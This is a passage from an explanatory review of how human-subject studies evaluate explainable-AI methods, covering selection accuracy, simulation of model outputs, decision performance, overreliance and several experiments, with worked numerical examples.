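The results fit this account fairly well. Before any conversation, people who saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method, picked the best classifier 79% of the time. With integrated gradients, they picked it only 21% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, so what the researchers found reasonable may not have looked reasonable to the participants.

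None of this undermines the comparison between chatbots, which was the study's purpose. All three groups took the same kind of test, so the larger improvement with the new chatbot suggests that people learned something from it. They may have learned how to read the heatmaps or which highlights count as good evidence. But someone who reads a heatmap correctly and then asks whether it looks sensible is still judging plausibility. The 79% is therefore poor evidence that Grad-CAM would help anyone choose between classifiers in practice.

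Plausibility was a much weaker guide in an earlier experiment without this kind of selection. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph with four possible classifications, each with its own explanation, and asked which was correct. Participants were right about 40% of the time, or 0.20 after correction. In a separate task, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong classifications convincing. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because these participants were choosing between classifications rather than between models.

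Which explanation scores higher can also depend on whether the right answer is the truth or the model's prediction. In the bird test in *Keeping Parts Honest*, people picked the true species about equally often with Grad-CAM (40.4%) and with ProtoViT (39.4%), which compares parts of the image with parts of earlier ones. They picked the model's prediction more often with ProtoViT (46.5%) than with Grad-CAM (38.4%). With only 33 participants, that gap may be due to chance, but a researcher who measured only how often people picked the true species would have missed it.

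### Right answers without the explanation

Correcting for guessing accounts for luck, but people can still work out some answers from the options themselves. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered part of a photograph with a square, in one of two places, and asked people which version activated a unit more strongly. People who saw examples of what the unit detects were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of example. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. They could have reached that score using common sense, because a simple rule like "pick the version that leaves the main object visible" scored 63%.

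With the examples, people scored 16 to 18 percentage points above chance and 6 to 8 points higher than without them. Only the second difference measures the examples' value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines an explanation's utility in the same way, as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

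Researchers can sometimes prevent the problem in how they design the questions. Towers and colleagues paired each of their 20 game screens with all four agents, so the screen alone gave no clue to the agent's goal. Anyone who ignored the explanation would get 25% right on average.

An explanation can also contain the answer. In the apartment example, a table of contributions for each of the two new apartments would end with the model's price, so participants would only have to compare two totals. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes for a similar reason. If one of four explanations for a photograph of a cat were labelled "cat", participants could choose it without looking at the explanation itself.

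When a study hides information, participants may no longer be testing the explanation that real users would see. Some of the explanations in that study compared parts of a photograph with typical parts from training images. The researchers left out the numerical similarity scores and other technical details, which had overwhelmed people in trial runs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the models use these scores, and that showing the typical parts separately for each class also misrepresents the way many such models work. The simplified version may be the only one that laypeople can follow, but results with it don't show how well the full version works.

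A useful check is to measure how well someone could do while ignoring the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did this for tests in which language models, rather than people, judge whether an explanation fits certain marked words. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number of marks in the wrong items, scored 96.9%, while the language models, which read the explanations, scored 83.8%. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to the main result, which would be just as sensible in a study with people.

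### Small mistakes and large ones

Selection accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, however close they were. In the earlier example, the model priced two apartments at $630,000 and $645,000. Suppose one person guesses $700,000 and $710,000. He correctly picks the second apartment as the more expensive, although he is off by $70,000 and $65,000. Another person guesses $640,000 and $635,000. She picks the wrong apartment but is off by only $10,000 on each. An explanation that moved people from the second pair of guesses to the first would raise selection accuracy but also increase prediction error.

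The same problem arises when people choose between models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, picking the middling classifier instead of the best one would lower accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and picking the worst would lower it by 27.6. Someone who picks the best classifier three times out of five and the worst twice has a selection accuracy of 60% and loses 11.0 points on average. Someone who picks the best twice and the middling one three times has a selection accuracy of 40% but loses 7.5 points on average. If the aim is to end up with an accurate classifier, the second person did better. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the average loss as well as the share of right answers.

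### When selection is the right outcome

Selection accuracy is most useful when the real task is also to pick from a short list. A company choosing which of two models to deploy, for example, doesn't need its staff to predict either model's exact output. Normally it could compare the models' test scores, but explanations become valuable when those scores are misleading, as they were for Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifiers.

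A study of this decision should use models that someone might be torn between, and a random sample of their explanations rather than ones picked to be helpful. Its comparison group should see whatever the company would otherwise rely on, such as test scores and sample outputs. If people choose better models with the explanations than without them, the explanations were useful for that decision, even if people chose by how plausible the explanations seemed. Plausibility would then be a good guide to which model to use, and the company wouldn't need its staff to understand the models.

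Selection also suits models that output one of a few categories. If the model outputs yes or no and the participant has to pick which, selection accuracy is 100% minus prediction error, and mistakes don't differ in size.

Multiple choice is harder to justify when researchers invent the options. An engineer trying to work out why an agent misbehaves usually has to come up with the possible goals herself, and she may not think of the right one. She doesn't usually have a list of four that is certain to include it.

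## What does it show that people predict the model better?

Researchers can test simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output themselves, so they don't have to invent options for people to choose from. The results still depend on which inputs people have to predict, whether they can see the explanation while predicting, and how well they would have guessed without it.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

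*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the two main versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

The invented apartment model can illustrate both kinds of question. In a forward question, participants would read a description of a new apartment and predict the model's price. In a counterfactual question, they would see the 80-square-metre apartment, its price of $650,000 and the explanation, and predict the price without the second bathroom. Someone who had read the table could subtract $90,000 and answer $560,000, while someone who had read the fluent sentence would know only that the price would be lower.

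In *Rules or Weights?*, a study of 340 people, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked participants to change one feature of an input so that the model's output would switch to the other category. Participants did worse at this than at forward simulation. The researchers attribute the difference to having to reason backwards from an output to an input.

### Measuring the change

Let m be the model's output and g the person's guess. Then, averaged over people and inputs,

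change in prediction error = average |m − g| with the explanation − average |m − g| without it.

The bars mean that an error counts the same whether the guess is too high or too low. The formula also works for yes-or-no outputs if researchers count yes as 1 and no as 0, so that each wrong guess has an error of 1. If people guess wrong 40% of the time without the explanation and 28% of the time with it, the change is −12 percentage points. Many researchers instead report accuracy, which would rise by 12 points.

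An explanation can also reduce prediction error while lowering selection accuracy, the reverse of the earlier example. Suppose the model prices two apartments at $300,000 and $320,000. Without an explanation, someone guesses that the model's prices are $400,000 and $420,000. She is off by $100,000 on each but correctly identifies which apartment the model prices higher. With an explanation, she guesses $315,000 and $305,000. Her average error falls to $15,000, but she now picks the wrong apartment as the more expensive one.

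Picking the more expensive apartment depends only on the difference between the prices, so overestimating both by the same amount does no harm. Small errors in opposite directions can reverse the order. The guesses are certain to be in the right order only if each is off by less than half the gap between the prices, which here is $10,000. The later guesses are more useful to a seller who wants to know what price the model will give her apartment, while the earlier ones are more useful to a buyer who wants to know which apartment the model ranks higher.

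### Predicting the model or predicting the truth

In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the simplest model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, this gives

2 × $350,000 + 1,530 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,970,000.

The apartment sold for $2,530,000. An estate agent who guessed that price exactly would have a prediction error of $560,000, because the error is measured against the model's prediction.

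People who saw this formula predicted the model significantly better than the other groups. People who saw the eight-feature model's formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. The researchers suspect information overload, and eight multiplications are probably more than most people will do for a small online payment.

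The formula stayed on the screen during the test, so people may have achieved low errors just by doing the arithmetic. But some seem to have learned the formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's sale price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the short formula used on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to that prediction.

People who can't see a model's formula may assume that the model has common sense. One test apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the two-feature model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who couldn't see the formula guessed lower, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the odd layout. People who can predict such a mistake may still fail to correct it, so whether better predictions lead to better decisions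 needs a separate test.

With yes-or-no outputs, it is harder to tell whether someone is predicting the model or the truth. If a model is right 83% of the time, a person who knows nothing about the model but gives the right answer every time will predict its output correctly 83% of the time. An explanation that taught people about the subject could raise their scores without teaching them anything about the model.

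### Hase and Bansal's experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) dealt with this problem by choosing test inputs on which the model was right exactly half the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%, the same as guessing at random. In the forward test, they also explained some inputs and tested people on others, so that no explanation could contain the answer. For comparison, they measured how well people did after seeing the same examples without explanations. They also made people answer every question, because otherwise people could do well by answering only the few cases an explanation covered and skipping the rest.

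The experiment used two models. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts about a person to predict whether she earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's list of weighted features
- an anchor, which is a rule such as "if the review contains this word, the output is almost always positive"
- a prototype, which is a typical case that resembles the input, with the features that make it similar
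- a decision-boundary explanation, which changes the input step by step until the output flips
- a composite of the other four.

In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with their true categories and the model's outputs, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true category and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output.

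The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's explanation gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained in the altered version, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Among people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

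Anchors could be less useful. For another review, the anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive output. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and people could not use it to predict the model's new output. An explanation can correctly identify what was sufficient for an output without showing what would change it.

The researchers tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten of the others twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. In the table below, a gain is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, in percentage points, across both kinds of test. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation showed why the model gave its output.

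| Explanation | Gain, reviews | Rating, reviews | Gain, incomes | Rating, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 4.78 | 11.25 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 3.86 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 4.45 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 3.85 | 5.27 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 4.47 | 0.33 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. When the researchers grouped the results by kind of test, the only significant result was a gain of 9.53 points with prototypes in the counterfactual test, with an interval of about 1 to 18. In the forward test, accuracy with prototypes fell by 2.64 points. Perhaps prototypes help only when people can compare them directly with the input.

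Even the two significant gains are weak evidence. The researchers made twenty comparisons, ten for each way of grouping the results, and at the 5% level about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The intervals are also too wide to rank the methods. On the income data, LIME gained 6 points more than the decision-boundary explanations, but that difference is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. With about four tests for each combination of explanation and model, the experiment could have detected only large effects.

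Balancing also has a drawback, because real models of this kind are right far more than half the time. In an invented example, people without an explanation correctly predict a model's output in 80% of cases where the model is right and 50% where it is wrong. With an explanation, they predict correctly in 70% of both. Their accuracy rises from 65% to 70% on a balanced test, but falls from about 75% to 70% on a random sample of inputs if the model is right 83% of the time. The balanced test better measures whether people learned something about the model, while the random sample better measures how well they would predict it in ordinary use. Readers can work out either figure if researchers report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs.

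### Did the ratings predict the gains?

In the counterfactual test, participants rated each explanation and used it to predict an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately with the explanations they rated highly. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and for incomes the range was −2.6 to 5.3.

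These ranges include zero, but also relationships large enough to matter. If each extra point on the scale went with 5 more percentage points of accuracy, explanations rated 6 would lead to about 20 points more accuracy than explanations rated 2. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out an association.

Across the five methods, the correlation between average rating and gain, calculated from the table above, is 0.50 for reviews and 0.54 for incomes. With so few methods, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to nearly 1. Each correlation also depends on a single method. The figure for reviews drops to zero without the decision-boundary explanations, and the figure for incomes drops to zero without LIME. The composite explanations had the second-highest rating on incomes and the smallest gain.

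The relationship between participants' ratings and their accuracy may also depend on the quality of the explanations. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted charts, the two correlated only when the highlights were fully correct.

### Taking the same test twice

Hase and Bansal's participants always made the same predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them. This design cancels out differences between people, since each person is compared with herself, but it creates two other problems.

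One other possible cause of improvement is regression to the mean. A person who would normally score 65% may score 50% on a bad day, and will probably do better next time even without an explanation. If a group starts unusually low, its later improvement can look like an effect of the explanation. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the overall average or, in one case, just over a point below it, so regression to the mean probably didn't produce their main results.

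Practice is harder to rule out. By the second round, participants had studied the examples twice and thought about every test question once, so they might have improved even if that round had contained no explanations. On incomes, the average gain across the five methods was 4.7 points, but nobody can tell how much of this came from practice. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect. If one group had gone through both rounds without explanations, the researchers could have subtracted its gain from the others'.

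Another solution is to give each explanation to a different group of people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) did this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, after criticising Hase and Bansal's fixed order. This design needs more participants because differences between people add noise. Of the 1,150 people who provided data, 723 passed the checks for the main analysis, leaving about 30 in each group.

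### Which explanations help depends on the task

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap in three tasks where people had to predict a model's output. In the first, the model told wolves from huskies partly by the image background. In the second, the model sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox. For the first and third tasks, the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

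In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Every group but one saw one kind of heatmap during study, and no group saw heatmaps during the test. One group's heatmaps were placebic explanations, which software had drawn from the image without using the model. Including this group controls for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

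Average accuracy over the three rounds, for some of the groups, was as follows:

| Heatmap during study | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM reduced people's error in predicting the model from 38.4% to 17.5%. This is much stronger evidence that an explanation can help people predict a model than anything in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Saliency, the simplest gradient method, helped significantly with the leaves but not with the wolves and huskies. Grad-CAM's improvement with the leaves was not significant. No heatmap helped significantly with the foxes.

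Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Highlighting the background reveals that a model relies on snow, but if the model distinguishes foxes by the shape of their ears, highlighting the ears doesn't show which shape belongs to which kind of fox. In support of this, they found that the highlighted regions of the two categories looked most alike in the fox task. The idea is plausible, but the three tasks differed in other ways too.

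They report their main results as a ratio, dividing accuracy with the explanation by accuracy without it. For Grad-CAM with wolves and huskies, the ratio is 1.34. Ratios can mislead when the starting accuracies differ. Raising accuracy from 50% to 65% gives a ratio of 1.30 and prevents less than a third of the mistakes, while raising it from 80% to 100% prevents all of them but gives a ratio of only 1.25. Reporting both accuracies is safer.

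Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that no single form of explanation was best. Lists of weights helped people most with a model of wine quality, in which the features had roughly linear effects. Decision trees helped most with a model that classified mushrooms, in which the features had more complicated effects. People made worse forward predictions with the trees when they had to remember them instead of reading them.

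Researchers must decide whether participants can look at the explanations during the test. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the study images, so they had less to remember. The right choice depends on how the explanations will be used. An engineer looking into a strange output will normally have the explanation in front of her, while a driver anticipating her car's next move will not have time to read one.

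### Does a more correct explanation help more people?

Colin and colleagues found little sign that more faithful explanations help people predict a model better. They scored their heatmaps with a common measure of faithfulness, and some of the methods that scored best helped people least. But the heatmaps also differed in appearance and level of detail, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

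Baer and colleagues could isolate the effect of faithfulness because they had simulated the AI and knew exactly which part of each chart it used. They made the highlights overlap with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with about 50 people in each group. People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters, but small differences in it may have no noticeable effect on people.

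Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. An average can hide this pattern. If people guess wrong half the time without an explanation, a drop of 10 percentage points in their error rate could mean that everyone improved a little, or that one person in five learned to predict the model perfectly and the rest learned nothing. In the second case, a designer might add a short lesson on how to read the explanation, so researchers should report individual results.

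### When language models explain themselves

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-4, by now an old model, answer yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explain its answers. Participants then predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

The 28 participants were right 61.4% of the time without the explanations and 63.4% of the time with them, so their prediction error fell by 2.0 percentage points. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

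The gain in accuracy is about 15 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance or practice. Human participants' accuracy did not rise for two of the seven kinds of follow-up question, so Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" is too strong for them. The rise in confidence is more worrying, since people became much surer of predictions that were hardly any better.

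Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, knowing that the model had based its answer on free school lunches for eligible students helped people predict its answer to a related question about lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but not informative. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as a case where an explanation changed a right prediction to a wrong one.

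The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. When they added relevant facts to the original question, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When they reversed one of the question's assumptions, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When the follow-up question barely differed from the original, most people were right without any explanation by assuming the model would repeat its answer. Researchers can therefore make an explanation look more or less helpful by their choice of questions. They should use questions like those users will face, or at least report the results for each kind separately.

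### Partial credit

Scoring guesses as right or wrong can hide an improvement when the model has many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) showed 86 people an agent playing a game similar to tic-tac-toe on a 36-square board and asked them to predict four of its moves. Only 10 people got the first move right, 3 the second and 3 the third, while 80 got the fourth. With nearly everyone wrong or nearly everyone right on each move, the researchers found no significant differences between groups who had seen different explanations.

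The agent gave every square a value, which was its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing if it moved there. The researchers used these values to give partial credit:

loss in value = value of the square the agent chose − value of the square the person guessed.

The researchers also measured loss in rank, which is how many places the guessed square was below the chosen one in the agent's order of preference. The same loss in rank can mean different losses in value. For the first move, the agent's favourite square had a value of 0.2118 and its second choice 0.2009. For the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who guessed the second choice both times would lose one rank each time, but would lose 0.0109 in value on the first move and 0.0427, about four times as much, on the second. Ranks are easier to compare across models, but only values show how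 close the decision was.

Partial credit changed the conclusions very little. When Koujalgi and colleagues scored guesses by loss in rank, they found one significant difference between the groups, for the first move (p = 0.042). People who had seen one pair of explanations together guessed squares that averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who had seen no explanation. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked at several moves and scores. For two of the other moves, most people had guessed squares that the agent valued highly, so partial credit moved nearly everyone from failing to doing well. When the researchers applied the same methods to an earlier study in which the agent had only four options, they found no significant differences.

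Changing the task may achieve more than changing the scoring. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants then edited each review to lower the probability the model assigned to its original classification, without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw explanations only during training, and a test review followed every two training reviews so that they had less to remember.

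No explanation significantly improved people's yes-or-no predictions. For the more complex of the two models, people were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and 55.7% of the time with highlights and a list of the words most typical of each category, taken from a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one. Yet this explanation made people much better at editing. On the test reviews, they lowered the model's probability by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 without explanations, and switched its output 31.6% of the time instead of 12.4%.

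LIME, by contrast, did not improve people's editing of the test reviews, so the editing task revealed a difference between explanations that yes-or-no predictions had not. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few of the model's associations without learning how it combines them. A person can lower the model's probability just by finding and replacing a few words that matter, but has to weigh all the words in a review against each other to predict its category.

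## Do people who predict the model better also decide better?

A doctor who already has a model's diagnosis on her screen has to decide whether to follow it, not predict it. Even if she could have predicted the diagnosis exactly, she may not notice that it is wrong. Many models only advise a person who makes the final decision, and for those models the most important outcome is usually decision performance, the quality of the final decisions.

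### What to compare decisions with

Researchers need at least three baselines to interpret decision performance. The first is the performance of people who have no model, which shows whether the advice and explanation together help. The second is the performance of people who see only the advice, which shows whether the explanation adds anything. The third is the model's own accuracy. If people with the model do worse than the model alone, they would do better to accept all its advice.

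Leaving out a baseline can make a result impossible to interpret. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists used a model with explanations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with the system than without it. But none of them saw the model's predictions without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed a lot or nothing.

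Average accuracy also combines two opposite mistakes. A person can accept the model's advice when it is wrong, which is overreliance, or reject it when it is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce overreliance: getting people to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them judge how reliable the AI is, for instance with explanations. An explanation that mainly persuades people could increase overreliance.

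### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting an AI's answers and making decisions with its help. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

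The AI gave two kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. A rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, from which people could reason about the fat content. Both kinds could reveal a mistake. In one case, the example photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list for a plate of apples and beets included avocados and bacon.

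In the first experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Everyone saw one kind of explanation for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations, again split evenly between the two kinds.

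| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI (183 people)** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making one's own decision (65 people)** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the examples when they had to predict the AI and the rules when they had to make their own decisions. Yet the people making decisions were significantly better at overruling wrong recommendations with the examples. A designer who asked them which explanation they liked would have chosen the one with more overreliance. (The difference when the AI was right was not significant, and neither was the difference in overall accuracy.)

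Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results on a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output, may not predict results on the real task. Their evidence is stronger for preference, which reversed between the two tasks, than for performance. The two explanations tied on predictions and on decisions overall, but one made errors easier to catch, which the prediction test did not show. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments had a similar result.

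The prediction scores were also poor. Participants scored 64%, but they knew the true fat content and could have scored about 75% by always assuming that the AI was right. When the AI made a mistake, they predicted its answer only about 40% of the time. Every group saw explanations, so the tie may mean that both explanations helped equally or that neither helped. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results can't show whether the people who predict an AI best also make the best decisions with it.

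In the second experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. They could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. The 6-point gain from explanations is uncertain because the researchers' test (p = 0.02) treated the 2,016 answers as independent. Those answers came from only 84 people, just 19 of whom were in the group without explanations.

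The comparison between examples and rules is more reliable, because the same 65 people saw both and the statistical test accounted for this. It still depends on few decisions, since each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results, though they don't report the figures. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for tasks other than judging fat.

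Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. That may be right, but these participants were also a different group from the online workers, and if people had no preference, a split at least this lopsided would happen 23% of the time. Many said the examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the reverse of the online result.

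### The better explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong

Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. From the averages in the table, people would do equally well with either explanation when

78a + 63(1 − a) = 81a + 48(1 − a).

This simplifies to 15(1 − a) = 3a, so a = 15 ÷ 18, or about 83%. The examples are better below that accuracy, because the errors they help people catch outweigh the good advice they lead people to reject, and the rules are better above it. With the AI in the experiment, which was right 75% of the time, the examples are better by 1.5 percentage points. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the rules would be better by 2.1 points.

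The exact break-even accuracy is uncertain because the 3-point difference between 78% and 81% was not significant. If there is no true difference when the AI is right, the examples are better for any AI that ever makes mistakes. If the true difference is 6 points, the break-even accuracy falls to 15 ÷ 21, or 71%. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, although they might well learn to trust it more. Still, it gives researchers another reason to report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI outputs, since overall accuracy depends on the error rate of the AI they tested.

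The same calculation can show whether to have an explanation at all. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was

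0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

These explanations would improve average accuracy if the AI was right more than 4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 6.3), or 44%, of the time. But this calculation treats every misdiagnosis as equally harmful. If each extra mistake caused by wrong advice were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as each mistake the explanations prevented, the explanations would do more harm than good.

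Results also varied between people, which the average does not show. Khanna and colleagues report that competent participants who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost the most when the AI was wrong (12.4 points), while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. Showing explanations to only some users might therefore make sense.

### Persuasion and overreliance

Khanna and colleagues blame the harm on explanations that are equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. Participants treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also made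 people slower. The trade outlet DHInsights (2026) reports similar concerns from a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions.

More overreliance doesn't always mean worse decisions, however. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. If an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of its right advice and 10 points more of its wrong advice, their accuracy changes by

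0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5 points.

People shown this explanation overrely on the model more but decide better, because most of its advice is good. A researcher who measured only overreliance would reject the explanation, and one who measured only accuracy would miss that people had become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

Overreliance is also hard to measure, because people can agree with wrong advice without having relied on it. In the meal experiment, people who saw rules answered wrongly 52% of the time when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI were wrong 54% of the time. Many who agreed with a bad recommendation might therefore have made the same mistake on their own. Researchers can separate overreliance from such mistakes by asking for an answer before they show the advice, then counting how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This changes the task, though,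 since people who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice.

### Fraud analysts

Most of these experiments used students or online workers. Jesus and colleagues (2021) instead tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real purchases from an online merchant. The analysts' accuracy was significantly higher with explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the design had flattered the explanations, so they ran the experiment again with the same analysts, the same merchant and new purchases, but with conditions closer to the analysts' real work:

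| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, as in real reviews |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or refer to a senior analyst |
| Main outcome | Accuracy and similar measures | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Useless explanations as a control | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
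| Purchases for each explanation | 300 | 500 |

The new outcome, percent dollar regret, measures the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers assumed that a genuine purchase is worth four times its price, because the customer will probably come back. Declining one costs 0.8 times the price on average, since the customer may pay another way. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its price. So

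regret = (3 × approved fraud + 0.8 × declined genuine purchases) ÷ (4 × all genuine purchases),

with everything measured in dollars.

An analyst can be more accurate than another and still have higher regret, as an invented example shows. Suppose a merchant receives 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. A second analyst catches 8 of the frauds and wrongly declines 12 genuine purchases. She is right 81% of the time but loses only 7 × $300 + 12 × $80 = $3,060, a regret of 9.0%.

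In the real results below, the score is the model's estimate of how risky the purchase is, and the three named explanations are all lists of important features.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| … with TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
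| … with LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| … with random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| … with irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts much faster. The explanations did not significantly improve any outcome, and TreeSHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so it could have looked best or worst depending on which outcome was chosen. Neither its accuracy nor its regret differed significantly from that of the score alone.

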